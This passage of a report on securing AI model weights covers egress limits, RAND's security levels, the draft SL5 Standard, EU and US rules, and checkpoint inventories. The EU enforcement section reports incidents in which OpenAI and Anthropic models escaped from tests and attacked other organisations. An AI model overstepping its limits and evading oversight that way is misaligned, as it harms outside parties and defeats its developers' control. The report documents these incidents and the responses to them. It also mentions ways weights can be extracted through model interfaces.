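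Anthropic reported that setting up the controls had already helped by forcing it to find out what data normally leaves its systems. Without knowing this, a company can't choose a sensible limit or recognise unusual traffic. The standard as a whole covered criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that handle weights, but not insiders with that access or state hackers who target the company specifically. Egress limits ought to help against the attackers it left out too, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop them.

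In 2025 Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. According to the safety roadmap it has since published, the company was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, but it had not given the same attention to their physical security. It planned to put some systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

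The company had also built a prototype that checks whether replies from its public service come from a specific set of weights, the same kind of check that Rinberg and colleagues tested. The public roadmap gives no figure for any egress limit and doesn't include whether the 2025 limits have become stricter. Anthropic removed some details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but as a result outsiders can't work out how long it would take to send out a 58 GB or 5 GB copy.

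## RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard: rules for fewer copies

An egress limit does not protect copies of the weights outside the boundary where it applies. RAND's 2024 study therefore also has rules on where copies may be, who may make them and how people may work with them. The rules get stricter over five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the rules of the levels below it. RAND defines each level by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

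| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rule on copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in cloud data centres, with a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Only on servers, with a block on stray copies or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, and no direct reading of the weights |
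| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Only in setups that are physically separate from everything else |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | On an isolated network or inside special tamper-proof devices |

### From stray copies to isolated storage

At SL2, the company keeps weights on servers with access control and encryption, never on laptops. RAND says the weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A checkpoint folder on a well-run training cluster can satisfy this, but an export to a researcher's scratch directory probably doesn't.

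The summary of SL2 calls it critical to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, but the detailed rules are looser. They allow for untracked copies that researchers may have made on other servers. The company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

Searching for stray copies can greatly reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier invented example, a forgotten checkpoint had a 10% chance of being stolen per year. If a weekly search finds and deletes every stray copy, each one lasts three and a half days on average, and its chance of being stolen in that time is about 0.1%. But the search has to detect weights in whatever form people left them, including single shards, 4-bit conversions and encrypted files, and RAND doesn't explain how to do that.

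SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, even though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does cover them, and employees can no longer make their own copies. The company may have separate copies for training, research and serving, but several people must approve each new full copy. The machines that store weights can't also run less secure software or serve other organisations. Meta's storage clusters, which also hold data for Facebook and Instagram, wouldn't qualify. RAND's example of a suitable cloud is Amazon's service for the US government, rather than an ordinary AWS region.

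Individual approval can't work for recovery checkpoints, but RAND also allows a preapproved number of copies, as long as they stay within the access control system. A company could reasonably approve a rolling set once, such as the latest three checkpoints on a named storage system, and require new approval for any copy made elsewhere. That would limit how many checkpoints exist at once.

One suggestion at SL3 is for the security team to put a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses and raise an alarm if anyone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think such traps don't work, though a fake checkpoint would at least not stand out among thousands of real ones.

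SL4 doesn't set a lower number of copies. A company may have several protected setups, each with its own copy, and a setup can be anything from one server to a whole data centre. The aim is to give the weights their own machines, with a few well-defined connections to the outside. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer this, since the company's hardware needs at least its own room. Third parties never get access to the weights, so the outside staff who helped fix Beam's storage could have worked on such a system only if it kept the files out of their reach.

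SL5 allows two ways to store weights. The first is a network with no outside connection. Any data leaving it need the approval of several people and must travel on encrypted, easily destroyed media, each able to hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 405B, that is 8.1 GB, so a DVD would qualify, and RAND suggests optical discs. No more than 50 GB may leave per month. This fixed limit suits models much larger than Llama 3 405B, because that model's 4-bit weights could leave in just over four months.

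The second way is a device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the most valuable encryption keys. It would keep the weights inside a tamper-proof enclosure that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. It expected companies to train on isolated networks and serve users from the devices, which would be the only storage allowed to carry the full weights out of those networks.

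SL5 also forbids any backup way to recover the keys, so if the people who hold a key lose it, the data it protects are permanently lost. This hardly matters for a recovery checkpoint, because the training run saves another within minutes, but for an archive like the one Anthropic has promised to keep, it could mean losing a model permanently. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

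### Ways to work without a copy

Researchers copy weights because they need to work with them. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants even authorised users to access the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult. It describes three such interfaces. One, covered in the previous section, is an environment that runs any code but limits how much data comes out.

Another interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. To use the finished model, a researcher sends text and receives text. Fine-tuning needs two more functions. Write the model as y = f(x), where x is the input after its conversion to numbers and y is the output of the final layer. The researcher sends x and gets y back, then works out on a separate machine how far y is from what it should be. This error is L. The researcher then sends the gradient of L with respect to y, and the second function returns the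 gradient with respect to x:

∂L/∂x = (∂y/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂y

The result shows how to change the input to reduce the error. With these two functions, a researcher can train additional components that feed into the model or process its output, without reading the weights. Changing the weights themselves requires software inside the protected system to apply the update.

Small changes to such functions can make them unsafe. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any error measure the caller chooses. Even by sending normal requests, researchers have recovered the embedding matrices, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, of several OpenAI models. Some experts RAND consulted thought extracting a whole model this way would be very easy, while others called it obviously infeasible.

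The remaining interface is a sealed room or network. Engineers may run any code and see any output, but the computers have no outside connections, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves. This relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND thinks it is promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to expand. People inside can copy the weights as often as they like, but all the copies stay behind one set of controls, so they count as a single exposure.

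RAND admits that many existing workflows fit none of the three. Its examples are popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. These tools normally give the user all the weights.

Engineers could still do some debugging with narrow functions. When 32 neighbouring weights suddenly became enormous in one of Meta's runs, a function that returned only the largest value in each block of weights would have shown where to look. Faults that nobody has seen before are harder, because the security team can't review a function that nobody has thought of yet. An engineer hunting for such a fault would probably have to go to the sealed room.

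### How many people may have access

The experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For SL3, RAND set separate caps of 100 people who may run their own code with limited output, 50 who may enter an isolated network with direct access, and 20 who may make copies.

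The arithmetic used for the researchers who received LLaMA applies to employees too. Suppose each authorised person has an independent 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of leaking the weights, whether by choice or because someone steals their password. With 30 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% per year. With 500 people, it is about 39%. If a good interface made each person ten times less likely to leak, the risk with 500 people would fall to about 5%.

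A company can reduce the number of people with access or limit what each of them can do. RAND similarly writes that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. Until a company has tested its interfaces against a determined insider, the experts who want a very small group have the stronger case. After that, a few hundred people with narrow access could be safer than thirty who can read the weight files.

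Counting people also misses software, which makes nearly all the copies in a training run. Anyone who can change its code can send a copy somewhere else. RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait, for example 24 hours, so that others have time to object. Applying such a wait to all training code would be a serious burden, because engineers often interrupt a run to change it.

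### The draft SL5 Standard

RAND described SL5 in a few pages and left much of the engineering open. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to fill in the details. In a talk that May, *Security* (2025), its co-lead described it as around 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026, its technical side had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

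*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the group's first rules in a preliminary draft, version 0.1. Co-author Philip Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology. The acknowledgments include the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though the draft states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

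The SL5 Standard is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It expects SL5 to matter most for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. It argues that a model's value at that stage comes more from use inside the company than from customers, so the company gives up less by keeping the model on a closed network than it would today.

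The rules protect "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds the company has chosen. The draft doesn't say whether a checkpoint saved mid-run is a covered model. An early checkpoint would normally fall below any threshold, but one from the last week might well pass. The company can't know when the model passes without testing it, and by then it has already saved earlier checkpoints that may be almost as capable. Moving a running job into a protected building isn't practical either. The sensible reading is that a company should protect the whole run from the start if it expects the finished model to pass. The final standard ought to say this, because otherwise a company could treat every checkpoint before the final model as ordinary data.

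Covered models stay in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated sections of a larger closed network. Training, fine-tuning, serving and interpretability work take place inside an enclave because they need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single physical facility. A company can have several at different sites, but no network may link them directly. Any transfer too large for an enclave's limited outbound connection must travel on encrypted physical media.

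The enclaves also have stricter rules about code than RAND's sealed room, where engineers would be able to run whatever they liked. In an enclave, only tested and signed code runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can experiment freely in the wider closed network, but without the weights. Interpretability researchers whose tools already failed RAND's SL3 rules would therefore also lose the option of running them in a sealed room.

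To control copying, the draft SL5 Standard requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on covered models. At least one must be a custodian with the highest of five grades of vetting. The company decides which operations count as sensitive, so it could exempt automatic saves. The draft grades everyone by how close they get to the weights, but does not cap the number of authorised people. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the network, and an escort for anyone without the top grade, including suppliers' technicians.

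The draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives almost no rules on backing up or erasing weights. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. For the rest it relies on existing US government baselines, and a later version will explain how they apply. The closest it comes to an erasure rule is suggesting that a chip might wipe its sensitive data when it detects tampering. Starting with the slow measures is reasonable, but laboratories already need retention and deletion rules for checkpoints, which don't take years to prepare.

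### A frequent-saving run inside an enclave

Suppose a company trained a model the size of Llama 3 405B in an enclave and saved 4.86 TB about every four minutes. The draft doesn't work through such a case, but its rules imply the following for each storage tier:

| Storage tier | Can it be inside the enclave? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Yes | GPUs need security features that current ones only partly have |
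| Host memory and a neighbouring machine's memory | Yes | The copies arrive encrypted, so the host machines can't read them |
| Local drives | Yes | Technicians work under escort, and the company needs its own rule for faulty drives |
| Shared file system or object store | Yes, if all of it is in the same facility | The company can't use a service that spreads files over several sites |
| Storage at another site | Only in a second enclave | Full checkpoints have to go by courier |

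The second row is the biggest improvement on present practice. Under the draft, a GPU decrypts data only inside itself and encrypts it again before it reaches the host machine. An intruder who controlled the host's operating system would find only encrypted shards in its memory. The same applies to every tier further down, since the data would never leave the GPU in readable form. But a replacement GPU has to get the key for the shard it loads, so the system that hands out keys becomes the most valuable target in the building.

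Hardware like this isn't fully available. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial chipmakers don't claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. The task force plans to build prototypes of security measures for whole clusters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

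Storage inside the enclave can run at full speed, so a company can keep the four-minute checkpoint interval and still recover from the memory of other GPUs. The enclave rules cause the most difficulty when a company loses a whole site, for example in a fire. The outbound connection is far too slow for a full checkpoint, so the backup has to go by road or air.

Suppose a courier leaves every T hours and takes d hours to reach the second enclave. When the first site fails, the newest copy at the second site is between d and d + T hours old, so the average loss of work is:

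d + T/2

With a daily courier and a six-hour journey, the company would lose 18 hours of training on average and 30 at worst. With a weekly courier, it would lose 90 hours on average and just over a week at worst. On the Llama 3 cluster, those averages equal about 295,000 and nearly 1.5 million GPU-hours.

These are large amounts of computing, but whole sites rarely fail. If the chance of losing the site during the run were 1%, an invented figure, the expected loss would be 11 minutes of training with a daily courier and 54 minutes with a weekly one. Either is trivial in a 54-day run, and a company that had just lost its cluster would have much bigger problems than repeating a few days of work. A weekly courier seems the better choice for most of a run because it means about seven shipments of weights in transit instead of more than fifty. At the end, when the final model represents the whole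 cost of training, a special delivery makes sense, and the company only needs to send the 810 GB of 16-bit weights.

The draft requires encryption and physical safeguards for shipped media but no particular treatment after delivery. The company could encrypt each shipment with a new key and destroy that key when the next shipment arrives, so that old drives left at the second site would be unreadable.

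A company may be able to protect its checkpoints more cheaply within one facility. The draft requires enclave traffic between buildings to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when encrypted, so it seems to allow a company to store checkpoints in a separate building on the same campus and still copy them there at full speed. The checkpoints would survive a fire in the training hall, but not a flood or attack that hit the whole campus.

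Reinforcement learning would be harder to fit within these limits. The machines that generate rollouts would have to be in the same facility as the training machines, because they need new weights so often. For Beam, that would have meant more than 10,000 GPUs at one site. The sandboxes could stay outside, but the model's instructions to them would then use up the limited outbound bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, or sending only a broad plan for a less capable model to carry out.

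Training one model across several sites may be impossible under these rules. The draft offers only one method, which it calls speculative, in which separate sites run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. It lists as an open question whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state. If one can, backups might no longer need couriers either.

### What laboratories have claimed

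Laboratories are hard to place on RAND's scale from their public statements. Anthropic's May 2025 standard is one of the easier ones to compare because the company listed the attackers it covers. SL2 covers no insiders, while SL3 covers disgruntled employees whatever their access. Anthropic left out insiders who can reach the systems that handle weights, so its claim falls between SL2 and SL3. Its isolated environments would count towards the higher levels, but they were still prototypes in October 2026.

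In a later report on protecting AI companies' research ideas, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. RAND inferred this from the measures' similarity to ordinary good practice, which is weaker evidence than an audit. A company could have firewalls and hardware login keys and still not know how many checkpoints it holds, because a complete search for stray weights is harder to carry out.

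The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5 suggests that its members don't think any laboratory has reached that level yet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped to write the 2024 study, proposes a national programme to get there. In another report, on how governments might promote better security, RAND found that competitive pressure and inconsistent voluntary commitments raise doubts about leaving security to the companies. It also warned that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

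## The EU Code of Practice: a register of where weights are stored

RAND's levels and the draft SL5 Standard are only advice. The European Union has gone further, with a code of practice under which developers of the most capable models keep a register of every place they store weights. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

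### What the Code requires

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers weights, which it calls "model parameters". Under the chapter, a company accounts for every stored copy of an unreleased model by keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

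The register's stated aim is accountability over all copies, which a list of storage buckets doesn't achieve. Such a list wouldn't show that someone had added an export to a bucket last week, or that a supposedly deleted checkpoint was still there. But because the wording covers devices and locations, a company might think it enough to list each bucket once, however many checkpoints it holds.

Several other measures in the chapter affect how a company handles checkpoints:

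- Devices that store weights must raise an alert when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. A stray copy on one of the company's own managed servers wouldn't trigger it, so only the register would catch that one.
- The company encrypts weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer.
- Software may decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An unencrypted export on a researcher's drive would break this rule.
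- The company checks at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights.

A company can replace any of these measures, including the register, with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company publishes at most a summary of that report, so outsiders may never learn whether it keeps a register.

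The chapter also gives a company five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to send the AI Office a first report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A good register would let the company spend those five days investigating the theft instead of finding out what it had stored.

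### Which companies and models it covers

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to these models.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate, which may not require a register.

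The Code exempts a model from all the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption also means the duty to protect an old model can end while the company still has the weights. Anthropic's retired models, for example, will probably become exempt one by one as open models improve. If a model never becomes exempt, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

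The exemption is harder to apply to checkpoints. An early checkpoint is almost always worse than the best open model, so a company could argue that the checkpoint is exempt, even though the final checkpoint of the same run may be the most capable model in the world. The Code covers development before release, but it lets companies phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow. Starting the register with the first save is much easier than starting it halfway through a run, when the company has to search for copies that people have already made.

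The exemption also gives no method for comparing a specialised model with an open one. A model trained for hacking might do worse than an open model on most tests and still be better at hacking. A cautious company would apply the exemption only if the open model were at least as good at every dangerous task.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A law passed in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change this date. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The maximum fine for poor security is €15 million or 3% of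 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

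According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. In an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. The Commission asked about the incidents in which the two companies' models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Among other things, it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their security practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

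In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

None of the reported questions is specifically about where companies store their weights, so the register is still untested as a legal requirement. The Commission could ask to see one, since it has the power to demand documents that show compliance with the Act. But Bloomberg notes that the Act has exemptions for research, and a company might try to use them for checkpoints of a model it hasn't released.

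In November, several campaign groups and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, urges the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. An inspector could check a register fairly easily by picking stored checkpoints at random and looking each one up. If 5% were missing from the register, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. However, the inspector could sample only the storage that the company disclosed, and the riskiest copies may well be elsewhere.

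The UK also has a voluntary code on AI security, which the government published in January 2025 and hopes will help create a global standard. The code covers protecting and monitoring AI assets and disposing of data securely, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. A second editor had not yet checked the entry.

### California and New York

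California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest American equivalent. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't require any particular protection, so a company can comply without keeping a register.

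Its reporting rule is also much narrower than the EU's. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model and just kept it, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, whereas in the EU it would have five days to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state reworked it to follow California's approach closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Neither state's law requires a register of copies, but both could help indirectly, because a company that publishes a promise to track its weights would have to keep that promise.

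### How an inventory records a copy

An inventory useful for security needs an entry for each copy, not only for each device. The entry should be created by the software that writes the copy, because a researcher who plans to delete a file next week is unlikely to fill in a form about it. For a training checkpoint, the process could work like this:

1. Before saving, the training software opens an entry with a new identifier and gets a new encryption key for the checkpoint.
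2. Each GPU's process computes a hash of its shard, encrypts the shard and writes it to storage.
3. One process combines all the shards' hashes into a single hash for the whole checkpoint.
4. The software adds this hash to the entry, along with the location, the name of the key, the owner, the expiry date and the checkpoint's parent, meaning the checkpoint that training continued from.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes however large the file is, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different result. If h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the n shards, the hash of the whole checkpoint is:

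H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

The symbol ‖ means writing one hash after another. Anyone can later check whether a checkpoint is intact by recomputing H and comparing it with the entry.

Hashing checkpoints takes little storage or time. A checkpoint of Llama 3 405B with one shard for each of its 16,384 GPUs would have 524 KB of hashes, and the 20,200 checkpoints in Epoch's estimate would have about 10.6 GB. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, hashing an average shard of 300 MB takes 0.3 seconds, which the software can do in the background after the data leave the GPU.

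Opening the inventory entry before the save matters because failures interrupt some saves. Clean-up software can then use the incomplete entry to find leftover shards. The storage system can also reject any file that has no entry.

These are invented entries for one run, in which reinforcement learning follows 54 days of pretraining:

| Entry | Copy | Parent | Location | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
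| P54 | Last daily milestone of pretraining | P53 | Archive | Pretraining team | Never, but reviewed yearly |
| R700 | Recovery checkpoint from reinforcement learning | R699 | Cluster storage | Reinforcement learning team | After 3 hours |
| E12 | 16-bit export for testing | R650 | Test team's storage | A named tester | After 14 days |
| S3 | 4-bit serving file | E12 | Cloud provider | Serving team | When the model retires |

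The parent links record the lineage of each copy. Starting from S3, they lead back through E12 and R650 to the end of pretraining. If engineers find that R640 contained damaged weights, they can also follow the links forward to list everything that came from it, including the file that customers are using. Some models have several parents, like Beam, which started from an earlier checkpoint and learned from two specialist models.

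The inventory should keep a copy's entry after the copy is deleted. When a checkpoint expires, the software deletes it, destroys its key and records both dates. If stolen weights turn up years later, investigators can use the entry, and a watermark if the copy had one, to work out who could have taken them. The inventory would also help a thief, because it lists every copy and who can reach it. It should therefore name the keys without containing them, and be protected by controls at least as strict as those around the weights.

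### Model registries and signatures

Many companies already use a model registry, a catalogue of the models they have trained. In MLflow, an open-source tool, each registered model has numbered versions, and a version can link back to the training run that produced it. But teams normally register only the models they intend to test or release, so recovery checkpoints and quick exports often have no entry, although a thief can use them just as well.

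Model signing is a way to prove where a model came from. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signer approved exactly these files. By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. A company with a secret model would probably use its own keys instead, because the log could reveal when it finished a version.

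A signature would have addressed Wiz's warning that an attacker could replace Microsoft's public models with infected ones, provided that users checked the signature. It doesn't prevent theft, because a stolen model runs equally well without it. Signatures also make inventory entries harder to falsify. If the saving software signs each entry, an insider can't simply edit a copy's location or owner afterwards to hide it without anyone noticing.

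### What the hashes and records miss

A hash identifies only an exact copy of a file. Converting a checkpoint from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes every file, so the hashes no longer match. Quantizing the weights or changing the file format has the same effect, as does saving the model on a different number of GPUs, which divides it into different shards. A company that searches its servers for known hashes would find forgotten duplicates but miss the smaller converted copies that a thief would most want.

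Comparing the weights themselves works better. Suppose an original matrix contains the numbers 0.73, −0.21, 0.04 and −0.48, and a compressed copy has rounded them to 0.7, −0.2, 0 and −0.5. The hashes would have nothing in common, but a standard measure of similarity would show that the numbers are almost the same. If a is the list of original weights and b is the list from the suspicious file, the measure is:

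similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score here is 0.998, where 1 means that the lists are proportional. Two unrelated models should score close to 0 on a large sample. With 10,000 weights, chance would rarely push the score beyond 0.03 in either direction. The scanner would need only those 10,000 numbers from the original model, about 20 KB at 16 bits each.

This is a sketch, and the scanner only works if the sampled weights can be located in the suspicious file, which is difficult if a serving engine has reordered them. It can't recognise an encrypted file. It would also have difficulty distinguishing neighbouring checkpoints from the same run, so investigators would still need the records to identify the source. But it would help with the regular searches that RAND recommends at its second level, for which a list of hashes is not enough.

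A more basic problem is that copies made outside the system never get an entry. A researcher may load a registered checkpoint for a legitimate test and then write the weights to another drive, and a thief with a stolen password can do much the same. The inventory remains correct about every copy it lists but doesn't show that another exists.

The best remedy is to compare the inventory with the storage logs, which separately record reads. Every read of a complete checkpoint should match a restart, a planned test or a new inventory entry for a copy. If the logs show that an account read 810 GB on Tuesday night and nothing in the inventory explains it, the security team should ask the account's owner why. This works only if the logs record every read, and it doesn't cover copying from GPU or host memory.

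### A ledger for one hypothetical run

A full inventory of a run shows which copies matter. The example below is a company training a model the size of Llama 3 405B. It has finished pretraining, is improving the model with reinforcement learning, and already serves an earlier version to customers. A complete copy here means any set of files, or any group of GPUs, that holds all the weights of some version. All the numbers are invented assumptions:

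- Recovery: the run saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps the latest three. The storage service lets users restore deleted files for seven days, so another 168 checkpoints are still recoverable.
- Milestones: the company kept one checkpoint for each of the 54 days of pretraining in the cluster's storage, and a second set in another region under different administrators.
- Evaluation: the test team has 12 exports in its own storage, five researchers each have one on a different server, and an outside tester has one.
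- Reinforcement learning: 1,024 GPUs generate text, with 16 GPUs for each copy of the model, and the training GPUs hold one more copy. Temporary buffers don't count.
- Serving: the company's own service has one file and 50 loaded copies. A cloud provider has a file in each of two regions and another 50 loaded copies, all behind one set of controls.
- Leftovers: an abandoned compression experiment left three 4-bit models in an old project's storage.

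An intruder who breaks into the training cluster can reach everything in it, including its storage, but nothing outside it. The table therefore counts the cluster as one exposure, in the recovery row. The "after" columns assume that the company makes these changes:

- It turns off the seven-day recovery window for recovery checkpoints.
- It keeps one milestone for every nine days of pretraining, encrypts both sets before they leave the cluster's memory, and holds the keys only in the cluster. The remote set is then useless to a thief who hasn't also broken into the cluster.
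- It deletes all the exports and leftovers. Testers, including the outside one, send requests to two copies that run inside the cluster.

| Kind of copy | Complete copies before | Independent exposures before | Complete copies after | Independent exposures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (and the cluster itself) | 171 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Milestones | 108 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 18 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
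| Reinforcement learning | 65 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Serving | 103 | 2 | 103 | 2 |
| Leftovers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 468 | 12 | 185 | 3 |

The company has removed 60% of the copies and 75% of the exposures. If the cluster and the two serving systems each have a 1% chance of a theft per year, each of the other nine exposures has a 5% chance, and the thefts are independent, these changes reduce the chance of at least one theft in a year from 39% to 3%.

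Nearly all of the benefit comes from deleting a few small files. The exports and leftovers are only 21 of the 468 copies but account for eight of the 12 exposures, and deleting just those 21 would cut the yearly risk from 39% to about 8%. Deleting only the recoverable checkpoints and surplus milestones would remove 264 copies and about 1.3 PB of data but leave the risk at 39%. A storage team that wanted to save money would probably start with those, because they take up the most space.

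The changes have drawbacks. Engineers can no longer restore a recovery checkpoint they deleted by mistake, and researchers lose most of the daily milestones. Moving the tests into the cluster also gives more people a reason to connect to it, which could make a break-in there more likely. Even if that tripled the cluster's yearly risk to 3%, the total would be only about 5%.

The remaining exposures are harder to remove. The company needs the cluster to train and its own service to reach customers. It could drop the cloud provider, as it would have to at RAND's fourth level, but would then lose the customers who buy through that provider.

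The totals also depend on the ledger being complete. Suppose a researcher copied an export to an unregistered server before the clean-up, and this copy has the 10% yearly risk used earlier for a forgotten checkpoint. The ledger would still show three exposures and a yearly risk of 3%, but the real risk would be nearly 13%.

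## Pythia and OLMo: why researchers want intermediate checkpoints

The clean-up in that hypothetical ledger kept only six of the 54 daily milestones from pretraining. Researchers would want the other 48, because checkpoints saved partway through training let them study when a model learned something and from what. Most published work of this kind uses Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers publicly released their intermediate checkpoints.

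### The public collections

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced 16 language models for studying how training works, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 from every 1,000th step to the end. At 16 bits per weight, all 154 copies of the largest model take about 3.7 TB, which is less than one full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B.

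The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo models, now spelled "Olmo". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, for which Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints, training data and code. The newest release in the line is Olmicro, from 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a modern successor to Pythia, whose largest model does no better than guessing on the MMLU exam. Olmicro has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

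Much larger models are also available with intermediate checkpoints. In September 2026, IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models with these checkpoints and their training data, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest has 375 billion weights, nearly as many as Llama 3 405B.

Theft isn't a concern for these checkpoints, because anyone can download them and the finished models. Extra copies do no harm and make the files harder to lose. A lab that keeps its weights private could use its checkpoints for the same research, but it would have to protect every copy.

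### When memorized text and new abilities appear

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used Pythia's checkpoints to find out when this begins. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For a Pythia model with a billion weights, they picked 32 memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data and 32 that appeared five times or fewer. They compared these with two groups of 32 passages the model had not memorized.

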